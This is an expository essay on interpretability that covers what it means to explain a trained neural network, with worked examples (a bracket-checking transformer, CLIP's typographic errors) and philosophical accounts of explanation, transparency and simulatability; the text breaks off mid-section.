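# What counts as an explanation of a neural network

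## What it means to explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well on a collection of examples. The finished network may translate text or recognise animals even though no one has worked out a method for doing either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that developers need only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

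Interpretability is the field that tries to understand trained networks. Its researchers use "explanation" for several different things: a display of the network's insides that a person can follow, a measurement showing that some piece of information is present, an experiment in which disabling a part changes the output, and an account of why training produced that part. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Telling them apart takes some background on what a network consists of and how training produces it.

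### Weights, activations and training

The stored numbers are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with the input. The smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice replaces negative sums with zero.

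Training needs a score, called the *training objective* or *loss*. For a network that chooses between answers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

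In a network with a single weight *w*, suppose the output is *w* times the input and the loss is the squared error. If *w* is 0.2, the input is 2 and the target output is 1, then the output is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. The derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −2.4, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. Raising *w* by a tenth of 2.4, or 0.24, brings it to 0.44, the output to 0.88 and the loss to about 0.014. Training a large network repeats this step many thousands of times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

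Each training step depends almost entirely on the loss, though engineers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. So a weight has its final value because many small changes lowered the loss on the training examples, and training doesn't record what the weight is for. The loss can also fail to capture what the designers wanted, since it covers only the examples they collected. The computation that results from training is the *learned program*, which no person wrote.

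### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the subsequent computation in terms of a *residual stream* at each token position. The stream begins as the token's vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last step turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

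Two kinds of layer do the writing. An attention layer contains several *attention heads*, and a head moves information between positions. For position *i* it computes a set of proportions A(i,j), one for each position *j* that it can draw on, which add up to one. It then writes

h(i) = W_O × Σ_j A(i,j) × W_V × x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position *j* and W_V and W_O are matrices of weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that this splits into two separable jobs: the proportions fix where the information comes from, and the two matrices fix what information the head copies and how it writes it. The other kind of layer, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), is a bank of neurons that works on each position by itself. Elhage and colleagues made much less headway with MLP layers and left them out of most of their analysis, which was a large omission, since GPT-3 alternates the two kinds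 through 96 layers.

Heads and neurons, the parts defined by a network's architecture, turn out to be poor units for an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore speak of *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' values. A *circuit* is a subset of the parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour.

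Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give one of the most concrete examples of explaining a trained network. They trained networks on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, then looked for the circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights between them).

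### Programs by design and programs by search

Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. The comparison is fair except that a compiled program, unlike a trained network, once had source code that its programmer meant to be understood. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) builds a general argument on that difference.

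According to Flint, a designer who makes an artifact also makes a simple and accurate *helpful story* about it. The story is accurate if a person can treat it as the whole truth about the artifact without being harmed or surprised. For example, someone who stores data in a database can think in rows and tables and forget about the memory addresses underneath. Flint calls an artifact together with its helpful story an *abstraction layer*. Good designers stack these layers because they repeatedly stop to break their work into pieces that can each be described briefly. Search, in a sense that includes gradient descent, proposes a candidate, scores it and moves on without this step.

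Flint's example is a network that sorts lists of integers. The conditions are ideal, since the right answer is always known and training examples are free and unlimited. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not trust it with people's lives, because the tests can't show how it handles longer lists or larger integers than those tested. To trust it, he would go through it layer by layer, writing fragments of pseudocode (an informal program listing for human readers) until he could judge whether they form a correct sorting method. Someone who writes a sorting routine has already done this work by the time the routine is finished.

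Flint thinks search is unlikely to find a readable program by chance, because very few of the programs a network could implement divide into neat pieces, and even a network that started as one of them would probably drift away as training went on. This is plausible, but he presumes it and gives no measurements. He accepts that an artifact found by search can still have some kind of story. A classifier of cats and dogs has a good one for its user, who puts in a picture and gets back a label, but it has no story about how it works inside.

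In 2018, Daniel Filan described what it would take to explain a network after it has been trained. His aim, which he called *mechanistic transparency*, was to have tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode for its algorithm, which developers could understand without running the system. The pseudocode may contain big operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided each has pseudocode of its own, and so on down to fragments that a person could work through on paper in an hour. Filan also asked for what researchers now call *faithfulness*, a close match between the explanation and what the network computes. Substituting all the definitions back in should give the original network, or one so similar that the difference doesn't matter. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because describing a 256-layer network as its first 128 layers followed by its last 128 is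 perfectly faithful but doesn't help a developer understand it.

A critic objected at the time that a very capable network, trained for performance alone, would yield pseudocode with more modules and interactions than any team could follow. Filan hoped to avoid this by adding a simple quantity to the training objective that would make networks easier to understand. Later projects have tried related approaches. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that gradient descent can still train it and software can then convert it into a readable program. On small test problems, the restricted transformer performed about as well as an ordinary one of similar size. The sparse networks of Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce understandable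 networks by default, and at present the remedy is limited to small networks and can require far more computing power.

### Four questions about one network

Suppose an engineer trains a two-layer transformer to check whether the brackets in a string balance. This network is hypothetical, but its method resembles one that researchers wrote by hand for transformers. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews that handwritten method.

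The depth at any point in a string of brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far. A string balances exactly when its depth ends at zero and never goes below zero. The string `(())` has depths 1, 2, 1, 0, so it balances. The string `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, so it does not balance, even though it contains two brackets of each kind.

In the first layer, one attention head attends equally to every bracket up to the current one, counting an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1. It therefore outputs the depth divided by the position, which for `())(` gives 1, 0, −1/3, 0. A neuron in the first MLP layer, the "dip neuron", activates wherever that number is negative. A head in the second layer carries any such signal to the end of the string, where the last MLP layer combines it with the final depth to classify the string as balanced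 or unbalanced.

| Question | Answer for the bracket network |
| --- | --- |
| What does it compute? | Whether the depth ends at zero without ever going negative |
| How? | By averaging +1s and −1s, flagging negative averages and collecting the flags at the end |
| Why this output? | It rejected `())(` because the average is negative at the third bracket |
| Why is it built this way? | The training strings included misordered ones, on which counting alone fails, and two layers are enough to check order |

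Test scores do not settle the "what" question, because networks with similar scores can follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings, excluding every string that has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. On the remaining strings, a rule that only counts brackets gives the same answers as a rule that also checks their order. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On the excluded strings, some networks followed the ordering rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few used only the first bracket.

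Knowing how a network computes something can show that the first description of what it computes was wrong. Gao and colleagues found a sparse network that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, they predicted that the network would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The invented network has the same weakness, since one surplus closing bracket registers as −1/3 at position 3 and only −1/39 at position 39.

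"Why this output?" concerns a single case, and it has no definite answer until someone specifies the *target of explanation*, which is the exact fact to be explained and what to contrast it with. If the question is why the network rejects `())(` but accepts `(())`, the full answer is that the depth of `())(` goes negative. There are two sufficient reasons why it rejects `()))`, because the depth goes negative and also ends at −2. Sharkey and colleagues trace separate strands of research to the question about single decisions and to the question of how a network solves a whole class of problems.

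An older division, from the vision neuroscientist David Marr, helps sort the answers. He held that an information-processing system needs description at three levels: the task it performs and why that task is the right one, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. In the bracket network, the task is checking balance, the algorithm tracks the running depth, and the implementation is the particular heads and neurons (the chips can be ignored for most purposes). The same algorithm could run on other heads, and other algorithms could perform the same task, so evidence about one level may not settle another. Li and colleagues appeal to Marr for this reason when they use attention patterns as signs of which rule a network follows, without claiming that the patterns are the mechanism. Marr's levels don't cover the fourth question, how the system came to be this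 way.

### What each kind of explanation would report

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes an answer explanatory, but whichever view is right, researchers have to do different work to get each of the answers above.

*Inspection* means that a person reads the network, or a display made from it, and can follow what it does. An inspector of the bracket network would see the first head's flat attention pattern, read off the +1 and −1, work through `())(` on paper and predict the verdict. Experiments on people would have to test whether they can do this with a given display. The inspector would have learned very little from the flat pattern alone. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a mostly theoretical study of transformers that generate balanced brackets, argues that a pattern or a weight matrix viewed in isolation need not reveal the algorithm, because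 even uniform attention is enough to perform well.

*Diagnosis* means using instruments to establish that a certain structure or piece of information is present, and where. The usual instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Here a probe would recover the depth accurately from activations after the first attention layer and much less accurately from those before it. That would locate the depth but not establish that later layers use it. This difference matters in practice, because Li and colleagues found attention heads whose presence predicts that a network follows the ordering rule, yet disabling some of these heads made networks follow the rule better.

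To give a *causal account*, a researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how, then tests this by changing those parts. *Ablation* removes or overwrites an activation. If the account above is right, ablating the dip neuron should make the network accept `())(`, whose final depth is zero, but still reject `()))`, whose final depth is not. *Patching* copies an activation from a run on another input. Copying the dip neuron's value at the third bracket of `())(` into a run on `(())` should make the network reject `(())`, even though it is balanced. All three results together would be evidence that the neuron matters and that it works by the claimed route. Such evidence might be harder to interpret in an ordinary language model. *Failure by Interference* reports that, in models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, many heads and neurons contribute separately to closing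 a bracket, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones.

A *functional explanation* describes what a part contributes to the network's success at its task. The dip neuron, for example, catches strings that have the right count but the wrong order. This explanation depends on the task as well as the wiring. If the same neuron were in a network trained on the strings of Li and colleagues, where a wrong order always comes with a wrong count, ablating it would not reduce accuracy on the training data, although it would still change the network's answers on other strings.

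In that situation, it is puzzling that training builds an order check at all. An *origin explanation* has to say why this data and this objective produced this structure and not another. We can test such an explanation by changing the training and running it again. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with the same two bracket rules. They used a mathematical theory of learning to predict that adding a certain kind of string that both rules reject would make the ordering rule harder for training to reach. All 100 networks trained on the enriched data learned to count, whereas a minority of those trained on the original data had learned to check order. Adding another kind of string moved networks towards the ordering rule, again as predicted. But Wang and Murfet had chosen those strings to make the counting solution more complex by the theory's measure, and when they measured it,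 both solutions had become simpler, the ordering one by more.

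## What standard an explanation should meet

People who disagree about an explanation of a network are often answering different questions. They can settle whether the explanation is good only once they agree on what it is meant to explain and what it has to do to succeed. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards of success, and a claim about a network can meet one and fail another.

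### Writing down the target

A loose question leaves a lot open, as a case in Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* shows. CLIP is an image network that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found that they could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. When they labelled an apple "phone", CLIP classified it as a phone.

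An explanation can be tested only if the question it answers is specific. "Why does CLIP get this picture wrong?" is too vague. It leaves open whether the answer should describe the network's insides or its training, and it concerns a single picture, which might be a fluke. The word "wrong" is also doubtful, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with the text found beside them, and pictures with "phone" written in them may often have had captions about phones.

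| To be fixed | Entry for CLIP |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The name to which CLIP gives the highest score |
| Input range | Photographs of one household object carrying a legible label that names another |
| Contrast | The written word rather than the object's own name |
| Level | Groups of neurons and what they respond to |
| Intended use | Predicting which other pictures will fool it |

The next question is which neurons make CLIP classify pictures of this kind by the written word. Kästner and Crook report that researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This suggests an answer, the *label claim*: CLIP outputs "phone" because the written word activates neurons that also respond to pictures of phones, and the classification depends on those neurons. To test this, an experimenter could photograph the same apple with a blank label, so that only the word differs.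 They could then record the shared neurons' activations on the new photograph and copy them into the run on the "phone" photograph. If the claim is right, the output should change back to "apple".

How exact an explanation has to be depends on its use. Someone who wants to predict CLIP's behaviour can check the explanation by designing a picture that CLIP will misread, without running CLIP on it first. Someone who wants assurance that CLIP never ignores the object needs much more, because the explanation has to cover pictures that nobody has tried. Others want to improve a network's performance or find a bug. Some want to persuade a customer or an auditor that the network is sound, though few would admit it, and a display can be persuasive even if it hardly depends on the network's weights.

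### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. A law has to be true, and not by accident. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates this with the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Their contrasting example is a school board on which everyone happens to be bald. A statement saying so would be true, but only by coincidence, so it wouldn't be a law.

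For CLIP, the law might be that every network trained to match web pictures with text classifies a picture by any legible word in it. CLIP is such a network and the word on the label is "phone", so CLIP outputs "phone". The conclusion follows, but nobody has established the law. We could instead deduce the output arithmetically from CLIP's weights and the pixels, but that argument contains no law about networks and doesn't help us understand CLIP.

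We can also deduce a cause from its effect without explaining the cause. Given the supposed law, we can deduce from the answer "phone" that the label says "phone", but the answer doesn't explain why the label says that. The usual example in this objection to Hempel is a flagpole, whose height we can deduce from the length of its shadow.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), bases explanation on interventions. An intervention on X changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. If some intervention on X would change Y, then X is a cause of Y. An explanation has to show how Y would have differed if things had been different, and the relation it cites must hold over some range of interventions, though it needn't be a universal law. The label claim predicts that CLIP would answer "pizza" if the label said "pizza", "apple" if the label were blank, and "apple" if the label still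 said "phone" but the shared neurons took the values they have for a blank one. The backwards deduction fails this standard, because forcing CLIP's output to read "phone" doesn't change the ink on the label. A simple rule such as "CLIP goes by the written word" is enough to predict the first two answers but not the third, which requires the label claim. The rule therefore counts as an explanation for Woodward, though a shallow one.

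Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. By this standard, the label claim is only a sketch of a mechanism. A full description would include how earlier layers turn dark strokes on paper into a signal for the word, what happens to the signal from the apple, and how the last step weighs the two. A researcher could predict the effect of every intervention on the shared neurons without knowing any of this.

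Bas van Fraassen's account, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), puts more weight on the person asking. He analyses a why-question into a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast with it, and a standard of relevance set by the context, so the answer changes with the contrast. CLIP answers "phone" rather than "apple" because the word drives neurons on which the classification depends. It answers "phone" rather than "pizza" because the label reads "phone", and the neurons hardly matter to that explanation. If the contrast is with a network trained only on object categories, which might not do this, the explanation is that CLIP learned from text on the internet. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no real limit on relevance, so an astrological answer could count as an explanation for someone who thinks the stars are relevant.

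These accounts compete as theories of what explanation is, but a researcher can still use van Fraassen's contrast to specify the target, Woodward's questions as tests, and the definition of a mechanism to find missing steps. Woodward's standard is unusually practical for networks because experimenters can do things with a network that biologists cannot do with a brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that an experimenter can read every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment perfectly.

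### Transparency and opacity

Since researchers have all this access and still don't understand large networks, it is worth asking what exactly they lack. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. (This is unrelated to functional explanation.)
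- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew which model two standard software packages were meant to compute, but they found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Someone who understood the algorithm and code of a balloon-borne telescope could still miss the errors that cosmic rays cause by flipping bits in its hardware.

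Creel says that if we had the weights of a small network, we could trace every neuron's response to a picture and still not know why the network classified it as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. She concludes that we would lack functional transparency. For the same reason, she rejects the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test of whether a person could step through the calculation for an input in reasonable time. A person might easily follow one path through a system and still not understand the rest.

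Partial transparency can be enough for a particular job. Google researchers repeatedly altered random noise, keeping the changes that an image network scored as more like a dumbbell. The pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, probably because the training photographs rarely showed one without somebody lifting it. The researchers could then correct the training data, although they still didn't know the network's algorithm. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency.

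Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, instead distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, the training data produced its weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis of cancer by pointing to a patch on the X-ray, which is the sort of reason we can't get from an inference-opaque network. The doctor can also say that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer, which is the sort we can't get from a training-opaque network.

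Søgaard looks for the source of each kind of opacity by taking a model that everyone considers transparent, adding one property of neural networks, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules, and nobody can follow one with a million rules, so size alone can cause inference-opacity. A large model can still avoid training-opacity if it is a simple statistical model, because each of its numbers may be a count that anyone could redo from the data. Training-opacity comes from learning in small steps whose order affects the result. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because each weight depends on a long sequence of examples that nobody recorded.

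These are thought experiments that rest on intuitions about what people find easy to follow. Søgaard's further hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, is also less encouraging than it sounds, because "small" means roughly what a person can keep in mind. Pruning a million weights to a twentieth leaves 50,000, which he still considers far too many. Any explanation of a useful network therefore has to be a summary, and Søgaard proposes choosing the summary *a* that minimises

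discrepancy(*a*, network) + λ × size(*a*)

where λ expresses how much we care about brevity. He treats both opacities as forms of Creel's functional opacity. That sits awkwardly with her dumbbell example, in which learning about the training photographs counts as run transparency.

### Are there explanations inside the network?

A summary can match a network's outputs without describing how it produces them. To exclude such summaries, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *mechanistic interpretability* as the study of explanations with four properties. A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as the program that picks a word from the network's probabilities. An *ontic* explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives a continuous chain of causes from input to behaviour,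 and a *falsifiable* one makes predictions that could fail.

The label claim is model-level, ontic and falsifiable, but it leaves gaps in the causal chain. Functional explanations fall outside the definition altogether, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that appeal to a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". Origin explanations presumably do too, since they trace causes through training rather than through the finished network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard work outside the definition as useless.

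They also give a reason to expect such explanations to exist. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities from its training data, much as the equation of a pendulum replaces a long record of its positions. Those regularities must be present in the network as representations and computations on them. They call the ideal description of this structure, for a given range of inputs, the network's *ur-explanation*. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the activations s(i) that the explanation implies at each layer *i* should be close to the network's activations x(i), for all inputs in the range. *Behavioural* faithfulness only requires the final outputs to agree.

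The bracket-checking network described earlier shows that an explanation can predict a network's outputs without correctly describing how it computes them. Another correct way to check brackets is to keep deleting adjacent pairs `()` until none remain and see whether anything is left. Someone who claimed that the network works this way would predict its output on every string but be wrong about nearly all of the computation that produces it.

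An explanation needs to do more than match a network's activations closely because, as Filan pointed out, the full list of weights would pass that test and help nobody. An explanation in words, such as "these neurons respond to the word and the thing", can be easier to understand, but it implies no particular number at any layer until someone translates it. Formal tests of whether a network matches an algorithm depend on such a translation. The argument that networks contain explanations also has a gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a zip file can compress data without helping anyone understand it. Regularities inside a network therefore show that there is something to find, but people may not find it explanatory.

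To fill that gap, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a *principle of explanatory optimism*. A machine may use concepts that people don't understand. People might be able to learn some of these with effort, but others might always be beyond them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these *alien concepts*. The strong form of the principle holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good tools, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some class of explanatory complexity, which the paper leaves undefined.

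They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they think their field will hit insurmountable obstacles if the weak form is false. That seems right for anyone who hopes to explain a whole network, but it matters less for a single claim. Gao and colleagues could establish how a small network closes quotation marks without knowing whether its other concepts are alien. It is also hard to see what would refute the principle until someone defines the complexity class, since its defenders could always say that an apparent counterexample belongs to a higher class.

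### Ranking rival explanations

Faithfulness doesn't always settle which explanation to prefer. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, two research teams, one in 2023 and one in 2024, gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, which had learned an algorithmic task, but the mechanisms they proposed are incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Several of these have formulas, where E is the explanation and x is the observations used to build it.

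*Accuracy* is P(x | E), the probability of those observations if E is correct. *Fruitfulness* is the same probability for observations that weren't available when researchers made the explanation. *Co-explanation* measures how well E ties observations together:

log [ P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

Suppose that, according to E, CLIP is equally likely to read every label or to ignore every label. Then each of two label errors has probability 1/2, and the probability of both is also 1/2. If the errors were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. Co-explanation is therefore log 2, or one bit.

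An explanation E is *hard to vary* if small edits lower its score, log P(x | E) − k(E), where the first term measures accuracy and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose the label claim has an accuracy term of −10 bits and a complexity of 20 bits, so it scores −30. Adding the exception "unless the ink is blue" adds 6 bits of complexity. If the exception improves the accuracy term by 4 bits, the score falls to −32 and the original claim is better. If it improves the accuracy term by 9 bits, the score rises to −27, so the original claim was not hard to vary.

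Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the virtues to four methods. Grouping similar inputs into clusters is testable but identifies no causes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features have little effect on the original network's output, so they can act as free parameters that make the explanation easy to vary. Circuits identify causes well but do little to unify explanations, because researchers mostly study them one at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee from a shorter calculation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks.

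This is useful as a checklist, but we can't yet use it to choose between serious rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it), which can rank explanations differently. They call the choice of measure an open question. We also need a separate argument that simpler explanations of trained networks are more likely to be true. If Flint is right that search rarely finds programs that divide into neat pieces, the simpler of two explanations of a network might well be less faithful.

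### One right decomposition, or several?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They doubt that a network has a single correct division. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event for one purpose and as the work of ion channels for another, and neither description is the single correct one. Interpretability researchers often worry about *feature splitting*, in which a sparse autoencoder yields more or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices, but Williams and colleagues suggest that this is a problem only if one assumes there is one true set of features.

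This conflicts with the ur-explanation more than with the four-part definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, but they also argue that a network has a unique ur-explanation. Their evidence is that judging sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoids unwanted splitting and gives a unique answer. But that answer is unique only once researchers have chosen description length as the measure, so the pluralists seem to have the stronger argument. Pluralism doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. If the shared neurons in CLIP had no effect on its answer, the label claim would be false regardless of its intended use.

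Williams and colleagues also object to setting "mechanistic" work against the study of behaviour. Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and unusual errors can rule out some algorithms before anyone looks inside the network.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the word for a particular research community and, more loosely, for interpretability as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is a strict version of the narrow technical sense, but a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may report only a probe, so a reader has to check which kind of claim its evidence supports.

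Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that goal. When we call the lack of an interpretation "the problem", we mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. Stephen Casper applies similar reasoning to research tools in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), arguing that they should be judged by how useful they are for practical engineering tasks.

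Kästner and Crook imagine a system with CLIP's weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. On Krishnan's view, the goal is to catch weapons, so the operator might do better to test the scanner on weapons with text labels on them, retrain it and keep human inspectors. That makes sense once someone suspects that labels matter, but Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the weakness, which became easy to predict once researchers knew about the shared neurons. No one can test every picture, and an explanation can suggest which ones to try. Krishnan is still right that the explanation should be judged against other ways of reaching the same goal, which is a good reason to write the intended use into the target. If the goal is simply to know how a network works, only an explanation can meet it.

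### From a finding to a mechanism

A researcher still needs a way to judge how far a particular result goes towards establishing a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for this, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience. All five rest on the warning that results depend on how researchers measure. Patching, for example, can give different results depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the output.

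1. *Treat the explanatory object as a hypothesis.* In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read off task information after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. The word "phone" might likewise be spread over many of CLIP's neurons, with the conspicuous ones carrying only part of it.
2. *Separate information that is present from information that is used.* Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.
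3. *Separate causal relevance from causal role.* When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the same region they recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Networks can mislead in the opposite direction, because later parts may partly compensate for an ablated attention head and hide its contribution.
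4. *Separate the roles of parts from their organisation.* Mice preparing a movement show the relevant activity in both halves of the brain. It recovered after experimenters briefly silenced one half but not after they silenced both, so each half can sustain the activity and restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this.
5. *Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the object.* Some circuits in language models keep roughly the same algorithm across training and model size while different components carry it out. For these, the algorithm is a better thing to explain than any particular head.

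For the label claim, finding neurons that respond to both words and pictures shows only what information is present. The patching experiment with the blank label would test whether CLIP uses that information. Testing whether the neurons merge a word with the thing it names, or just signal that the image contains writing, would take further experiments, such as ones with labels in a language CLIP can't read.

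Hu and colleagues argue from examples and report no test of whether researchers who follow the principles reach better explanations. They also set no threshold for how much evidence each step needs. They allow a study to address only some of the questions and to return to them in any order. If a researcher found that the shared neurons differed between training runs but the preference for written words persisted, then under the fifth principle the researcher would have to change the "level" entry in the target.

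## Understanding by inspection

Whether a person can follow a network by reading it depends on the reader as well as the network, and researchers disagree about what the reader should be able to do afterwards.

### Running a model by hand

The best-known standard is *simulatability*, which Creel rejects. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can consider the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that people can disagree about what is reasonable by only a few orders of magnitude.

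A decision tree can pass one version of this test and fail another. A tree with 20 yes-no questions before each answer can have about a million endpoints. A person can follow a single prediction through it in a minute or two but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees are interpretable by nature, and says that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use his test, taking the model's size into account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, counts decision trees as simulatable only after restricting their depth.

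In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (2019), Matthew Barnett objected that the test excludes any system more capable than its reader. For example, Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations. If people could step through its decisions in a reasonable time, they could play as well as it does. People can't step through them that quickly, yet programmers understand how the method works.

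Barnett therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. A model has *decision simulatability* if a person can step through its procedure and reach the same output for any input. It has *theory simulatability* if a person who has studied it for a few hours can then run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search has theory simulatability, but an ordinary neural network doesn't, because people couldn't run it without the weights in front of them.

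One commenter on Barnett's post objected that nobody could remember all the questions in a large decision tree, so large trees aren't interpretable either. Barnett agreed and said that only small trees are interpretable. The critic replied that a task as complex as classifying images would always need a large one.

Another commenter suggested that the real distinction is compressibility. A person with enough time and paper can run any program, so what matters may be whether its description is short enough to remember. Barnett accepted that the two ideas are similar. They do come apart when an algorithm has a short description that nobody can find in the time allowed. To allow for this, the commenter proposed a measure that counts running time as well as length:

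Kt(x) = min over *p* of [ length(*p*) + log t(*p*) ]

where *p* is a program that produces *x* and t(*p*) is the time it takes. This is roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find *x* by trying out programs systematically, so it is closer to what a reader with a few hours can achieve.

The last objection was that someone could memorise the training algorithm, the starting weights and the data, and then retrain the network on paper. Barnett answered that this makes the training procedure transparent but not the model. He seems right, since a person who did this would have the trained weights and still not know how the network classifies anything.

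Barnett never meant his definition to be precise, and later suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name. The definition is still useful to experimenters because it gives them a test, which is to take the network away and see what the reader can do. The test has to include inputs that the network gets wrong, because a reader who has forgotten how the network works could match its correct answers just by doing the task.

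### What people look at, and whether it helps

Even a tiny network's weights usually look random to a reader who inspects them. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and that the random starting point of training determines which set the network learns.

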